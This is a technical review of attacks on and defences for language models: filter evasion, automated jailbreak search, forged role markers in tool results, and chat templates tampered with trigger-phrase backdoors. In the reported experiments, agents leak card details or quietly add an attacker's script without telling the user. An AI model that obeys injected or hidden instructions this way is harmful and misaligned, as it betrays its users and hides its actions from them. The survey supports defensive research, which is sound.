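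Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose detecting encoded text by counting characters per token. A BPE tokenizer has long tokens for ordinary English but splits enciphered text into short ones. One 613-character passage took 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter shift, it took 294, or 2.1 per token. A threshold between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer, separated about 20,000 English prompts from five encoded versions of each with at least 99.1% accuracy.

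The researchers chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, and no attacker tried to get around the method. Chinese and Arabic text also produces short tokens, so the method needs a second tokenizer to recognize these languages. The study leaves out encoded text in such scripts. Checking short windows of text can reveal an encoded passage inside normal text. Adding a single letter, as in TokenBreak, or splitting a request into ordinary words would hardly change the count.

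*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until a new check has classified it. An application can run that check when it decodes an attachment with ordinary software, but an external filter can't inspect text that the model decodes internally.

### Sharing the tokenizer and screening the answer

Giving the filter the model's own tokenizer removes differences in where the two place word boundaries, but it doesn't give the filter the model's knowledge. Llama Guard, for example, shares Llama 3's tokenizer but still missed more harmful requests when Geh and colleagues split them into tokens in unusual ways.

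Screening a model's answers can catch harmful requests that looked harmless. But Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could also make the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that checks only the answer cannot identify what those words refer to. Anthropic therefore replaced separate input and output filters with one that checks the answer together with the request.

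Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate per query fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The new design cost about 50% more to run.

Anthropic's next version also reads the protected model's internal state. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, scores the exchange using numbers the model already computes as it writes. If the score is high, a second filter built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the external filter make different mistakes, so together they miss less than either alone. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. The system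 refused 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a twentieth as much compute as the old design. Only someone who runs the model can build such a probe, so a business that rents a closed model has to rely on the provider.

Even a filter that can read the whole request may misclassify it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for universal jailbreaks, using only whether the filter had flagged each attempt. The method succeeded against Anthropic's filters and the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed filter, 92–100% of harmful prompts got through, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The method adds text before the question and leaves the question readable, so neither normalization nor a shared tokenizer would stop the attack.

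However, providers can detect such searches. OpenAI reports that by the end of UK AISI's tests, developing a universal attack triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary account would probably have lost access before the attack was finished. An attacker might still spread the attempts over many accounts, and neither company has published a test of that.

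## Experiments with forged and missing role markers

A chat model tells speakers apart by the role markers in its input, so a missing or forged marker can change its behaviour. In a template injection, text inside one message imitates the markers that end the message and open a new turn. Suppose the café's assistant can open web pages with a tool, and the owner asks it to look up a supplier's delivery times. The supplier's page contains copies of the markers that end a tool result and open a system message, followed by the words "Reply VIOLET". The model receives what looks like a short tool result followed by a new system message.

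### When the markers are missing

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed or replaced the role markers around the harmful requests in AdvBench. In a second attack, they kept the markers but began the assistant's turn with the start of a compliant answer, so that the model would continue it. The table shows how often the classifier Llama Guard 2 rated the answers of four open models as harmful.

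| Model | Normal template | No markers | OpenAI's ChatML format | Answer already begun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |

Llama 3 answered half of the requests when they had no role markers, but almost none when they were in ChatML, which is not its own format. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on a recognizable conversation format than on its own markers. Vicuna's refusals were much weaker in ChatML.

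Only someone who controls the raw prompt can leave out the role markers, because a chat service normally adds them itself. Jiang and colleagues left them out with GPT-3.5, whose harmful answers rose from 6.3% to 76.9%, but the interfaces of Gemini and Claude didn't allow it. An operator can also leave them out by accident, by running a downloaded model without its template, and the model may then answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. The eight models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

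Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. A model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position in the prompt, which in a chat format is occupied by a marker. Each position can use information only from earlier ones, so only the markers after the user's message can collect information about the request. Leong and colleagues call these markers the template region, and they tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families to see whether refusals depend on it.

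They first measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions. Each of a model's many attention heads gives every earlier position a weight. For each head, the researchers added up the weights on a region and compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length:

shift = (average weight for harmful requests) − (average weight for harmless requests)

Across the models, attention shifted from the request to the template region when the request was harmful. For example, a head that gave the template region a total weight of 0.7 for harmful requests and 0.4 for harmless ones would have a shift of 0.3.

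Attention weights alone don't prove that a region influences the answer, so the researchers also used activation patching. They gave the model a harmful request, replaced its internal numbers in one region with those from a harmless request, and measured the effect on the probability of compliance:

effect = P(comply, with numbers replaced) − P(comply)

Replacing the numbers in the template region had a larger effect than replacing those in the request. In another test, changing only the template region made the models comply with harmful requests whose wording stayed the same. Some of this dependence on the template is unavoidable, because the answer has to start from the last position, which is part of the template. This dependence would explain why a model that can recognize a harmful request may still answer it when the markers are gone.

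Both groups tried remedies. Leong and colleagues trained detectors of harmful content on the template region, ran them while the model was writing its answer, and adjusted the model's internal state when the detectors found such content. This made jailbreaks significantly less successful, but it requires access to the model's internals. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of their own attacks. After 20 passes through the examples, the attack without markers no longer worked, and the attack that supplied the start of the answer worked 1.9% of the time. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The test used new requests but the same attacks as in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a different alteration of the template.

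### Forged turns in tool results

Developers train agents, models that act through tools, to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user, the assistant and finally tool output. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether forged role markers can raise the priority of an instruction in a tool result. The baseline was a plain-text injection, with a sentence telling the agent to ignore all earlier instructions followed by the attacker's instruction. The forged version put the same first sentence inside the markers of a system message and the same instruction inside those of a user message, so any difference in success comes from the markers.

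On the AgentDojo tests, the average success rate for six open models rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent it rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The researchers also forged a whole conversation of seven turns, in which a fake user and a fake assistant gradually agree that the attacker's action is necessary. These are the results on AgentDojo:

| Model | Plain text | Forged markers | Forged conversation |
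| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 13.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 48.1% |
| Grok 2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 11.1% |

The forged markers helped the attacker on every model. The longer conversation strengthened the effect on four models and weakened it on two. The attacks also disrupted the users' tasks. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of these tasks without an attack, 50.9% under the plain-text attack and 28.3% with forged markers.

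The templates of closed models are secret, so Chang and colleagues attacked these models with role markers from open models. Markers from gpt-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Grok 2's markers raised the rate against Grok 3 from 8.2% to 37.0%, but Gemma 3's hardly changed it against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers infer that many closed models have templates similar to those of open models from the same developer. But text that resembles a marker may be enough, whatever the real template looks like. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they don't see which token ids the server produces.

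Defences that add text to the prompt did little to stop the attacks. On Qwen3 and Grok 3, Chang and colleagues tried warning the model about embedded instructions, enclosing tool output in delimiters, and repeating the user's request after it. Even with these defences, attacks with forged role markers succeeded more often than the plain-text attack did with no defence. Two injection detectors lowered the success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged one, and the agent often couldn't finish its task without it.

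A filter could instead search tool results for markers and delete them. To get around such a filter, Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the template's characters, and the attack still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tested. Writing the markers in homoglyphs, however, lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss, the same rates as for plain text. Both changes alter the markers' spelling and token ids together, so these results don't show which of the two the models respond to.

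### Keeping the text fixed and changing the ids

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving models the same bytes in different tokens. As in the earlier example from Qwen3, a tokenizer can turn a marker into one reserved id or several ordinary ones. The researchers placed a forged block in a tool result. It closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and reopens the user's turn. They then prepared four versions of each test case:

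| Version | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved | One reserved id each | Usual tokens |
| Split | Several ordinary tokens each | Usual tokens |
| Matched | One reserved id each | Some ordinary words cut more finely |
| Plain text | Role labels in words, such as "System:" | Usual tokens |

The matched version is a control for length. Splitting the markers removes the reserved ids but also adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which could change the model's behaviour on its own. The matched version has exactly as many tokens as the split one and spells the same text, but keeps the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues define the value of the reserved ids as the gap between the two attack success rates (ASR):

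Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

On GLM-4.5, for example, the attack succeeded in 71.1% of the matched cases and 11.1% of the split cases, so Δ is 60.0 percentage points.

The researchers ran 400 cases for each of InjecAgent's two kinds of attack. In "direct harm", the injected instruction is to use a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" it is to send out the user's data. The first five columns of numbers in the table are for direct harm.

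| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain text | Δ | Δ, data stealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

On the first three models, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens had almost no effect, since the reserved and matched versions differed by at most 1.7 points. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split markers worked worse than plain role labels, so the spelling of the marker gave the attacker no advantage.

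Zhan and colleagues ran every comparison three to five times and counted a gap only if it was statistically significant each time. The large gaps persisted when they drew new samples of cases, and when they put the control's extra tokens next to the marker instead of at the start of the tool result. Gaps were also similar when they ran the models with a second program.

Qwen3 8B behaved differently because it responded to the marker's spelling. Capitalizing one letter in each split marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged, lowered the success rate by 39.1 points. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With this switched off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved ids rose slightly, and Δ grew to 49.8 points. Qwen3 can apparently use its reasoning to work out from the text that a new turn has begun, which it doesn't need to do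 when the reserved id is present.

The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, where the model must carry out a whole task and the forged block succeeded less often to begin with. Across 409 combinations of user task and attacker goal, Δ was 10.3 points for Qwen3 8B and 6.8 for Qwen3 32B. The effect was larger in some parts of the benchmark. In the travel tasks of a separate run, Qwen3 8B carried out the attacker's goal in 30.2% of matched cases and 4.7% of split ones.

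### Replacing the marker's vector

Each reserved id has its own embedding vector. To test whether this vector causes the effect, Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vector at each reserved marker and kept the token sequence unchanged. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Vector at the marker | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of the vectors of its ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
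| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |

On both models, the vector of a different reserved token worked about as well as the real one. On Llama 3.1, the vector of a similar ordinary token also worked about as well. The model therefore responds to a kind of vector, and the token id matters because it normally supplies a vector of that kind.

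The preference for reserved markers probably comes from chat training, where they appear only where a turn begins or ends. Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly three models favoured the attacker's tool over the user's, before and after instruction tuning. All three tuned versions favoured the attacker's tool more when the forged markers had their reserved ids. In the untuned versions, the reserved ids made no difference or slightly weakened the attack.

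An attacker can't replace embeddings inside someone else's model, but can type ordinary tokens whose embeddings are similar to those of reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues credit this idea to MetaBreak, a jailbreak that uses such substitutes to get past filters that remove reserved tokens.

To see how much an attacker could recover, the researchers assumed a tokenizer that encodes all copied markers as ordinary text. They tried six simple respellings fixed in advance, then searched 115 to 133 alternatives for each model. They chose the best alternative on one set of cases and tested it on another.

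| Model | No defence | Best of six respellings | Best found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The defence reduced the attacker's success by up to 51.8 points against the simple respellings, but by only 1.6 to 12.2 points against the search. The best spelling on the first three models was a nearby ordinary token. On Llama 3.1 it was the fourteenth most similar token, and no misspelling of the marker came close to it. The search needs the model's embeddings, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

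### An experiment in which the spelling mattered more

Yang and colleagues, who devised nameless tokenization, published their experiments in the same month as Zhan and colleagues and seemed to find the opposite. They gave five models ordinary text tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and ended the text with an injected instruction to reply with a fixed string instead. In the main attack, a forged block closed the user's turn, added a one-word assistant answer, and opened a new user turn with the instruction.

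When the system message only described the task, the injection succeeded 62.4% of the time with no markers, 92.8% with markers encoded as ordinary text and 99.9% with markers encoded as reserved ids. Adding the marker text raised the success rate by 30.4 points, and using the reserved ids raised it by another 7.1. Misspelled markers worked about as well as correctly spelled ones encoded as ordinary text, with a success rate of 93.0%.

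The researchers then expanded the system message to say that the user's text was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The table compares the two conditions.

| Model | Task only: no marker | Task only: as text | Task only: reserved id | With warning: no marker | With warning: as text | With warning: reserved id |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
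| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

With the warning, the average effect of the id rises to about 27 points and that of the appearance falls to about 10. Results varied widely between models. The warning protected Gemma 4 against nearly all injections but did not help gpt-oss. Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 followed the warning when the injection was plain text, but almost never when the forged turn had reserved ids.

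The success of a forged tool result also depended heavily on its token ids. Only two of the models have a template with a tool role, and the attack never succeeded on one of them, Ministral 3. On the other, Qwen3.8, encoding the markers as text lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 14.5% without the warning, and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it.

### Why the two papers disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the different results, because both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its reserved ids made a difference of 58.2 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, and of 48.3 points once Yang and colleagues added their warning. The tasks and prompts must therefore account for much of the disagreement.

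In the text tasks, the injection was already part of the user's message, so a forged user turn did not raise its rank. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the injection started in a tool result, the lowest rank, and the forged block moved it into a system turn. The injection also had to make the agent use a harmful tool or give away data, which a model has more reason to resist than replying with a code.

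The order of the comparison also matters, because Yang and colleagues measured what the marker's appearance added first, and then what the id added to that. On Llama 3.1, the appearance alone raised the success rate to 99.7%, so the id could add at most 0.3 points. On Ministral 3, where there was more room, the id added 32.8 points. An experiment can't measure how much authority a marker adds if the model already follows any injected instruction.

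This ceiling doesn't explain every result. When a second injected instruction was worded as a request for a verification code, Ministral 3 complied about two-thirds of the time whether there was no marker, a marker as text or a marker with its reserved id. So the wording of the instruction can change the marker's effect even when compliance is below the ceiling. Nobody has yet varied the injection's position, its goal and the system message one at a time on the same models, so neither 7 points nor 58 is a good general estimate of the effect.

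An earlier test also failed to show the effect because scores were already near the maximum. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for effective forged templates. The program generates many variants of known templates, maps each to a point in a numerical space, and uses earlier results to choose the next point to try. It needs no access to the target's weights. Its templates succeeded in 79.76% of cases on average against seven closed agents in AgentDojo.

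Zhan and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues split the forged markers into single characters on Qwen3 8B, and that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on special tokens. Zhan and colleagues measured this probability on their own data. They forced the model to begin a tool call, then recorded the probability of the attacker's tool among the available tools. They kept only cases in which the forged markers worked and plain text failed.

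On Qwen3 8B, they too found that the probability barely changed, from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when the model was free to write its own response, the same character-by-character split lowered the attack's success by 54 percentage points. The probability was measured with the model forced to call some tool, so the measure misses one of the main ways an attack fails, which is that the model ignores the injection and calls no tool. On Llama 3.1, where the probability started slightly lower, it fell by 40 percentage points even with a tool call forced.

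### What each remedy achieves and costs

Yang and colleagues compared four ways to handle markers inside a message. Software can delete them, replace them with a placeholder, rewrite them in full-width letters, or leave the text as it is and encode it as ordinary tokens, as nameless tokenization does. To measure side effects, the researchers wrote 200 questions about text that contains markers, such as a log file. The model had to copy the text, name the first marker, count the markers or black them out. The table gives averages over the models, but the forged-tool column includes only the two models that have a tool role.

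| Treatment of markers | Forged turn, task only | Forged turn, with warning | Forged tool result, task only | Marker questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 69.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 74.6% | 42.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 77.8% | 37.7% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Rewrite in full-width letters | 94.7% | 47.3% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Encode as ordinary text | 92.8% | 43.4% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

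Deleting markers stopped forged user turns better than encoding them as ordinary text when the prompt had no warning, and about as well when it had one. The advantage probably arises because deletion also removes the marker's appearance. But deletion doesn't address misspelled markers or nearby ordinary tokens, and the model can't answer questions about the deleted text. Full-width letters have a further weakness, because a later NFKC step could turn them back into the original marker.

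Encoding the markers as ordinary text worked best against forged tool results and did the least damage to content. With no treatment, the models did badly on the marker questions because copying a marker meant producing the reserved token that ends their own turn. The 200 questions are artificial, however. A shop's chatbot may never receive a document that quotes role markers, so deleting them could lose almost no content.

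One attack, in which the forged block opens a system turn inside the user's message, became more successful when the markers lost their ids. Its average success rate rose from 46.9% with reserved ids to 68.0% under nameless tokenization, and on Llama 3.1 it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Reserved ids move the instruction out of the user's turn, but without them it stays in the message that the model is about to answer and still looks official. Deleting the markers also made this attack more successful, at 64.5%.

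The remaining remedy is to train models to separate instructions from data. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods on models with the same base and instruction tuning. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) labels each token with the part of the prompt it belongs to. ASIDE changes the network to represent instructions and data with different embeddings.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Plain text | Misspelled markers | Forged user turn | Forged system turn |
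| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No separation | 86.1% | 7.4% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 98.0% |
| No separation, nameless tokenization | 86.1% | 7.4% | 74.0% | 60.8% | 66.6% |
| ISE | 85.1% | 15.5% | 5.4% | 26.0% | 20.6% |
| ISE, nameless tokenization | 85.5% | 15.5% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| ASIDE | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that nameless tokenization does not improve a model with this kind of training. That holds for ASIDE but not for ISE, which lowered accuracy by only about one point. With ISE, nameless tokenization nearly eliminated the success of forged user turns but tripled that of forged system turns. An operator who combines ISE with nameless tokenization therefore has to test the combination.

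### Fixing the tokenizer or fixing the model

The main argument for fixing the tokenizer is that an operator can do it without retraining, even for models that people have already downloaded. The change also blocks the easiest attack, copying a marker from a public template, which requires no skill or search. In tests by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9% with the change and 89.1% without it, and the difference came from random variation in one model. Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder, which changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of users' tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points, so it doesn't rule out a small drop in task completion.

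For this change, the operator's software must keep track of which parts of the prompt are untrusted. Calling the splitting algorithm directly as a shortcut, without the steps that normally come before it, drops leading spaces and deletes emoji without an error message.

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option to encode markers as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens that the model's developer has declared "special". Many developers don't declare the markers for tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues built a forged block from such markers alone. On the four models they tested, encoding the markers as reserved ids rather than ordinary text increased the forgery's effect by 9.4 to 19.9 points. Attackers may therefore still be able to forge tool markers when an operator has turned the option on. This matters most for agents, which receive much of their untrusted text as tool results.

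The argument for fixing the model rather than the tokenizer is that the model learned in training to obey certain vectors and text that looks like a turn boundary. Changing the tokenizer leaves both behaviors in place, which is why the search by Zhan and colleagues recovered most of the attack's effectiveness. A tokenizer also can't stop injections written in plain language, which succeeded against several models without any markers.

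There is less evidence for training, though. ASIDE's near-perfect results come from a small set of research models tested against fixed attacks, not attackers who adapt to the defence, and its loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in a commercial product. Operators who run open models have good reason to fix the tokenizer now because it takes so little effort, but they should assume that a determined attacker can get around the fix. Only training can change how a model responds to text that imitates a marker. Zhan and colleagues suggest applying their fixed-bytes comparison to models trained to resist injection, such as those from StruQ and SecAlign. The comparison could show whether the training has removed the marker's authority or only taught the model to recognize familiar attacks.

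## Experiments with tampered templates and tokenizers

An attacker can use forged role markers only by getting text into the conversation. Someone who alters the files shipped with a model doesn't need this access, because the altered template or tokenizer runs on the victim's computer whenever anyone uses the model.

### How an altered file reaches a victim

Developers of open models typically publish weights at full precision, in files too large for many ordinary computers. Volunteers shrink the weights by quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, and upload the results as GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million such files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. Many people therefore get a model's weights, tokenizer and chat template from a stranger, and may have no reason to trust the file other than a high download count.

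The template is plain text in the file's metadata, so an attacker can replace it and upload the file again with the weights unchanged. The attacker could also plant a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning the weights, but editing text takes much less work than training.

To check for tampering, a user has to read the template inside the exact file that will run. Fogel (2025) pointed out in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that Hugging Face's model page displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often hold several versions of a model, compressed to different degrees, so an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a tampered one in the others. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running downloaded models, replied that users are responsible for choosing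 models they trust.

### A template with a condition

In the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, the template searches the user's latest message for a trigger phrase τ. If it finds the phrase, it adds the attacker's instruction π. Let T(m) be the prompt that the original template builds from the messages m. The tampered template T′ then builds:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

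T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The instruction goes into a system message, ahead of the operator's own. In a tampered version of the café's assistant, the trigger τ could be "espresso" and the instruction π could be "Reply VIOLET". A visitor who asks about opening hours would get a normal answer, but one who asks the price of an espresso would get "VIOLET".

The attacker chooses a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type, and has nothing more to do after uploading the file. The condition that checks for the phrase adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Without the phrase, the prompt is identical to the original one, so tests that don't include the phrase can't detect the change. A filter that reads only the user's message doesn't help, because the message is harmless and the template adds the instruction afterwards. A filter that checks the finished prompt would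 receive the instruction, though it might not flag it.

### Eighteen models and four engines

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or the tampered template, with or without "please answer precisely" in the prompt. When the prompt contained that phrase, the tampered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models.

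| Model | Original template, no trigger | Tampered template, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered that Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881, but he moved in 1884.

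With only the trigger phrase or only the tampered template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The largest change was 6.0 points, for gpt-oss-20b. Without the trigger phrase, the tampered template gives the model the same prompt as the original template, so any difference in that condition is noise.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so only when the trigger was present. They then included the address in about 90% of answers when instructed to make it visible, 81% when instructed to hide it in a comment in the page's code, and 67% when instructed to encode it in Base64.

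The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines (programs that load and run a model file): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger, accuracy on the factual questions was below 10% in all twelve combinations. The engine made little difference because all four ran the template from the file before the model received anything. But according to Fogel's earlier article, engines often use a built-in template for models with a standard format, so the risk is greater for models that need a custom one, for example to call tools or process images.

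None of these experiments tested the same instruction in an ordinary system prompt written by the operator. Models that follow system messages well should obey it there too, and in the Llama family the larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more reliably. So the fall from 90% to 15% mostly measures how well the models follow instructions. The more important result is that a stranger can write a system message that neither the user nor the operator sees.

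### Agents with a tampered template

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model is an agent, because an agent can act on it. Fogel and colleagues first tested two complete systems with fake data. They ran one of them, browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, with Qwen3 14B. The trigger was a page asking for a card number and security code. In all four purchases, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server and then completed the order normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

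The other system was OpenHands, a programming agent. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent made the requested changes but also added a link to the attacker's script, without mentioning the link in its explanation. The script then ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application. The researchers ran five trials with the phrase and five without it, and the files from the trials without it did not contain the link.

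They then used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. In Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeds if the agent uses a malicious tool placed among its legitimate ones. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
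| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without an active backdoor was at most 0.8%. The paper's total of 3,868 episodes equals four conditions of 967 cases each (567 plus 400) for a single model, so the total over three models is probably larger.

Qwen3 8B's low score on AgentDojo is hard to interpret. In about 46% of its failures, the model reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. In 15% it miscopied the attacker's account number. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the model is worse at carrying out the attacker's instruction, not safer. But they gave the other two models ready-made details for the tool call, which Qwen3 didn't get, so the comparison is uneven.

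The attack also disrupted the users' own tasks. On AgentDojo, Mistral 8B completed 35.0% of them with the original template and 15.7% with the triggered backdoor, while gpt-oss-20b's completion rate fell from 54.4% to 34.0%. Some users would notice that the agent had failed, even if they couldn't tell why.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. Enclosing tool output in delimiters had no measurable effect on AgentDojo. On Agent Security Bench, delimiters lowered the attack success rate for Mistral 8B from 83.0% to 78.7%, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 82.0%. A warning about injected instructions lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed no legitimate tasks, even when it was not under attack. The defences were predictably weak because they protect against instructions in tool results, whereas the template puts its instruction in the system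 message.

### Hub scanners and what a user can check

The researchers uploaded several tampered GGUF files to Hugging Face, waited for its automated security scans, and then removed the files. The scans looked for known malware, unsafe ways of loading data, and malicious code, and raised no warning. The paper documents this with a screenshot of one model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4. This documentation is thin, but the result is plausible because the templates contained only ordinary conditions and text. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, leaves open how often people have published such templates with bad intent.

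Two of the paper's four authors, including Fogel, work at Pillar Security, which sells software for detecting tampered templates, and the other two work at Fujitsu Research of Europe. Pillar benefits if customers believe that free scanners miss this threat. But the researchers published their templates, code and raw results, and anyone with an ordinary graphics card can repeat the basic demonstration in a few minutes.

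They also released a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and lists every line that differs. A user with a trustworthy original can find an added condition this way. However, many differences are legitimate, because organizations add their own system prompts and adjust role markers. If most downloaded templates differ from the original, someone has to read each difference.

A hub could instead search for the combination typical of this attack: a loop over the messages, a check for a fixed phrase in the user's text, and an extra system instruction after the check. According to Fogel and colleagues, such a search would have flagged both tampered files in their evaluation. An attacker who expects the search can encode the phrase or spread the condition over several blocks, so this method would mainly catch careless attempts.

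### Safety rules in a template

Operators can also use chat templates for defense. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that delete role markers from the user's text and label the rest as untrusted. They argue that such rules are harder to get around than a system prompt, because the template applies them before the model reads anything and users can't change them. They then sent 100 jailbreak prompts to each of seven models.

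On average, the seven models refused 61% of the prompts with no added protection, 67% with a safety-oriented system prompt, 69% with the template alone and 73% with both. The template did better than the system prompt by about two percentage points, a difference that chance could explain with 700 prompts, and it did worse on two models. On Mistral, it left refusals at 29%, while the system prompt raised them to 39%. On Llama 3.1, the combination (63%) did worse than either measure alone. Still, the evidence that the two measures together usually help is stronger than the evidence that the template works better than the system prompt. The models almost never refused the harmless prompts, but these were simple factual questions that even a cautious model would be expected to answer.

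None of this protects against a tampered template, since an attacker who replaces the file also removes the safety rules in it.

### Templates that run code

A template can also attack the computer that renders it. Jinja2, the template language, runs inside Python, and its expressions can read the attributes of Python objects. A template can follow these attributes from one object to the next until it reaches functions that run operating-system commands. Jinja2 has a restricted mode, called a sandbox, that blocks this route, but the programmer has to enable it.

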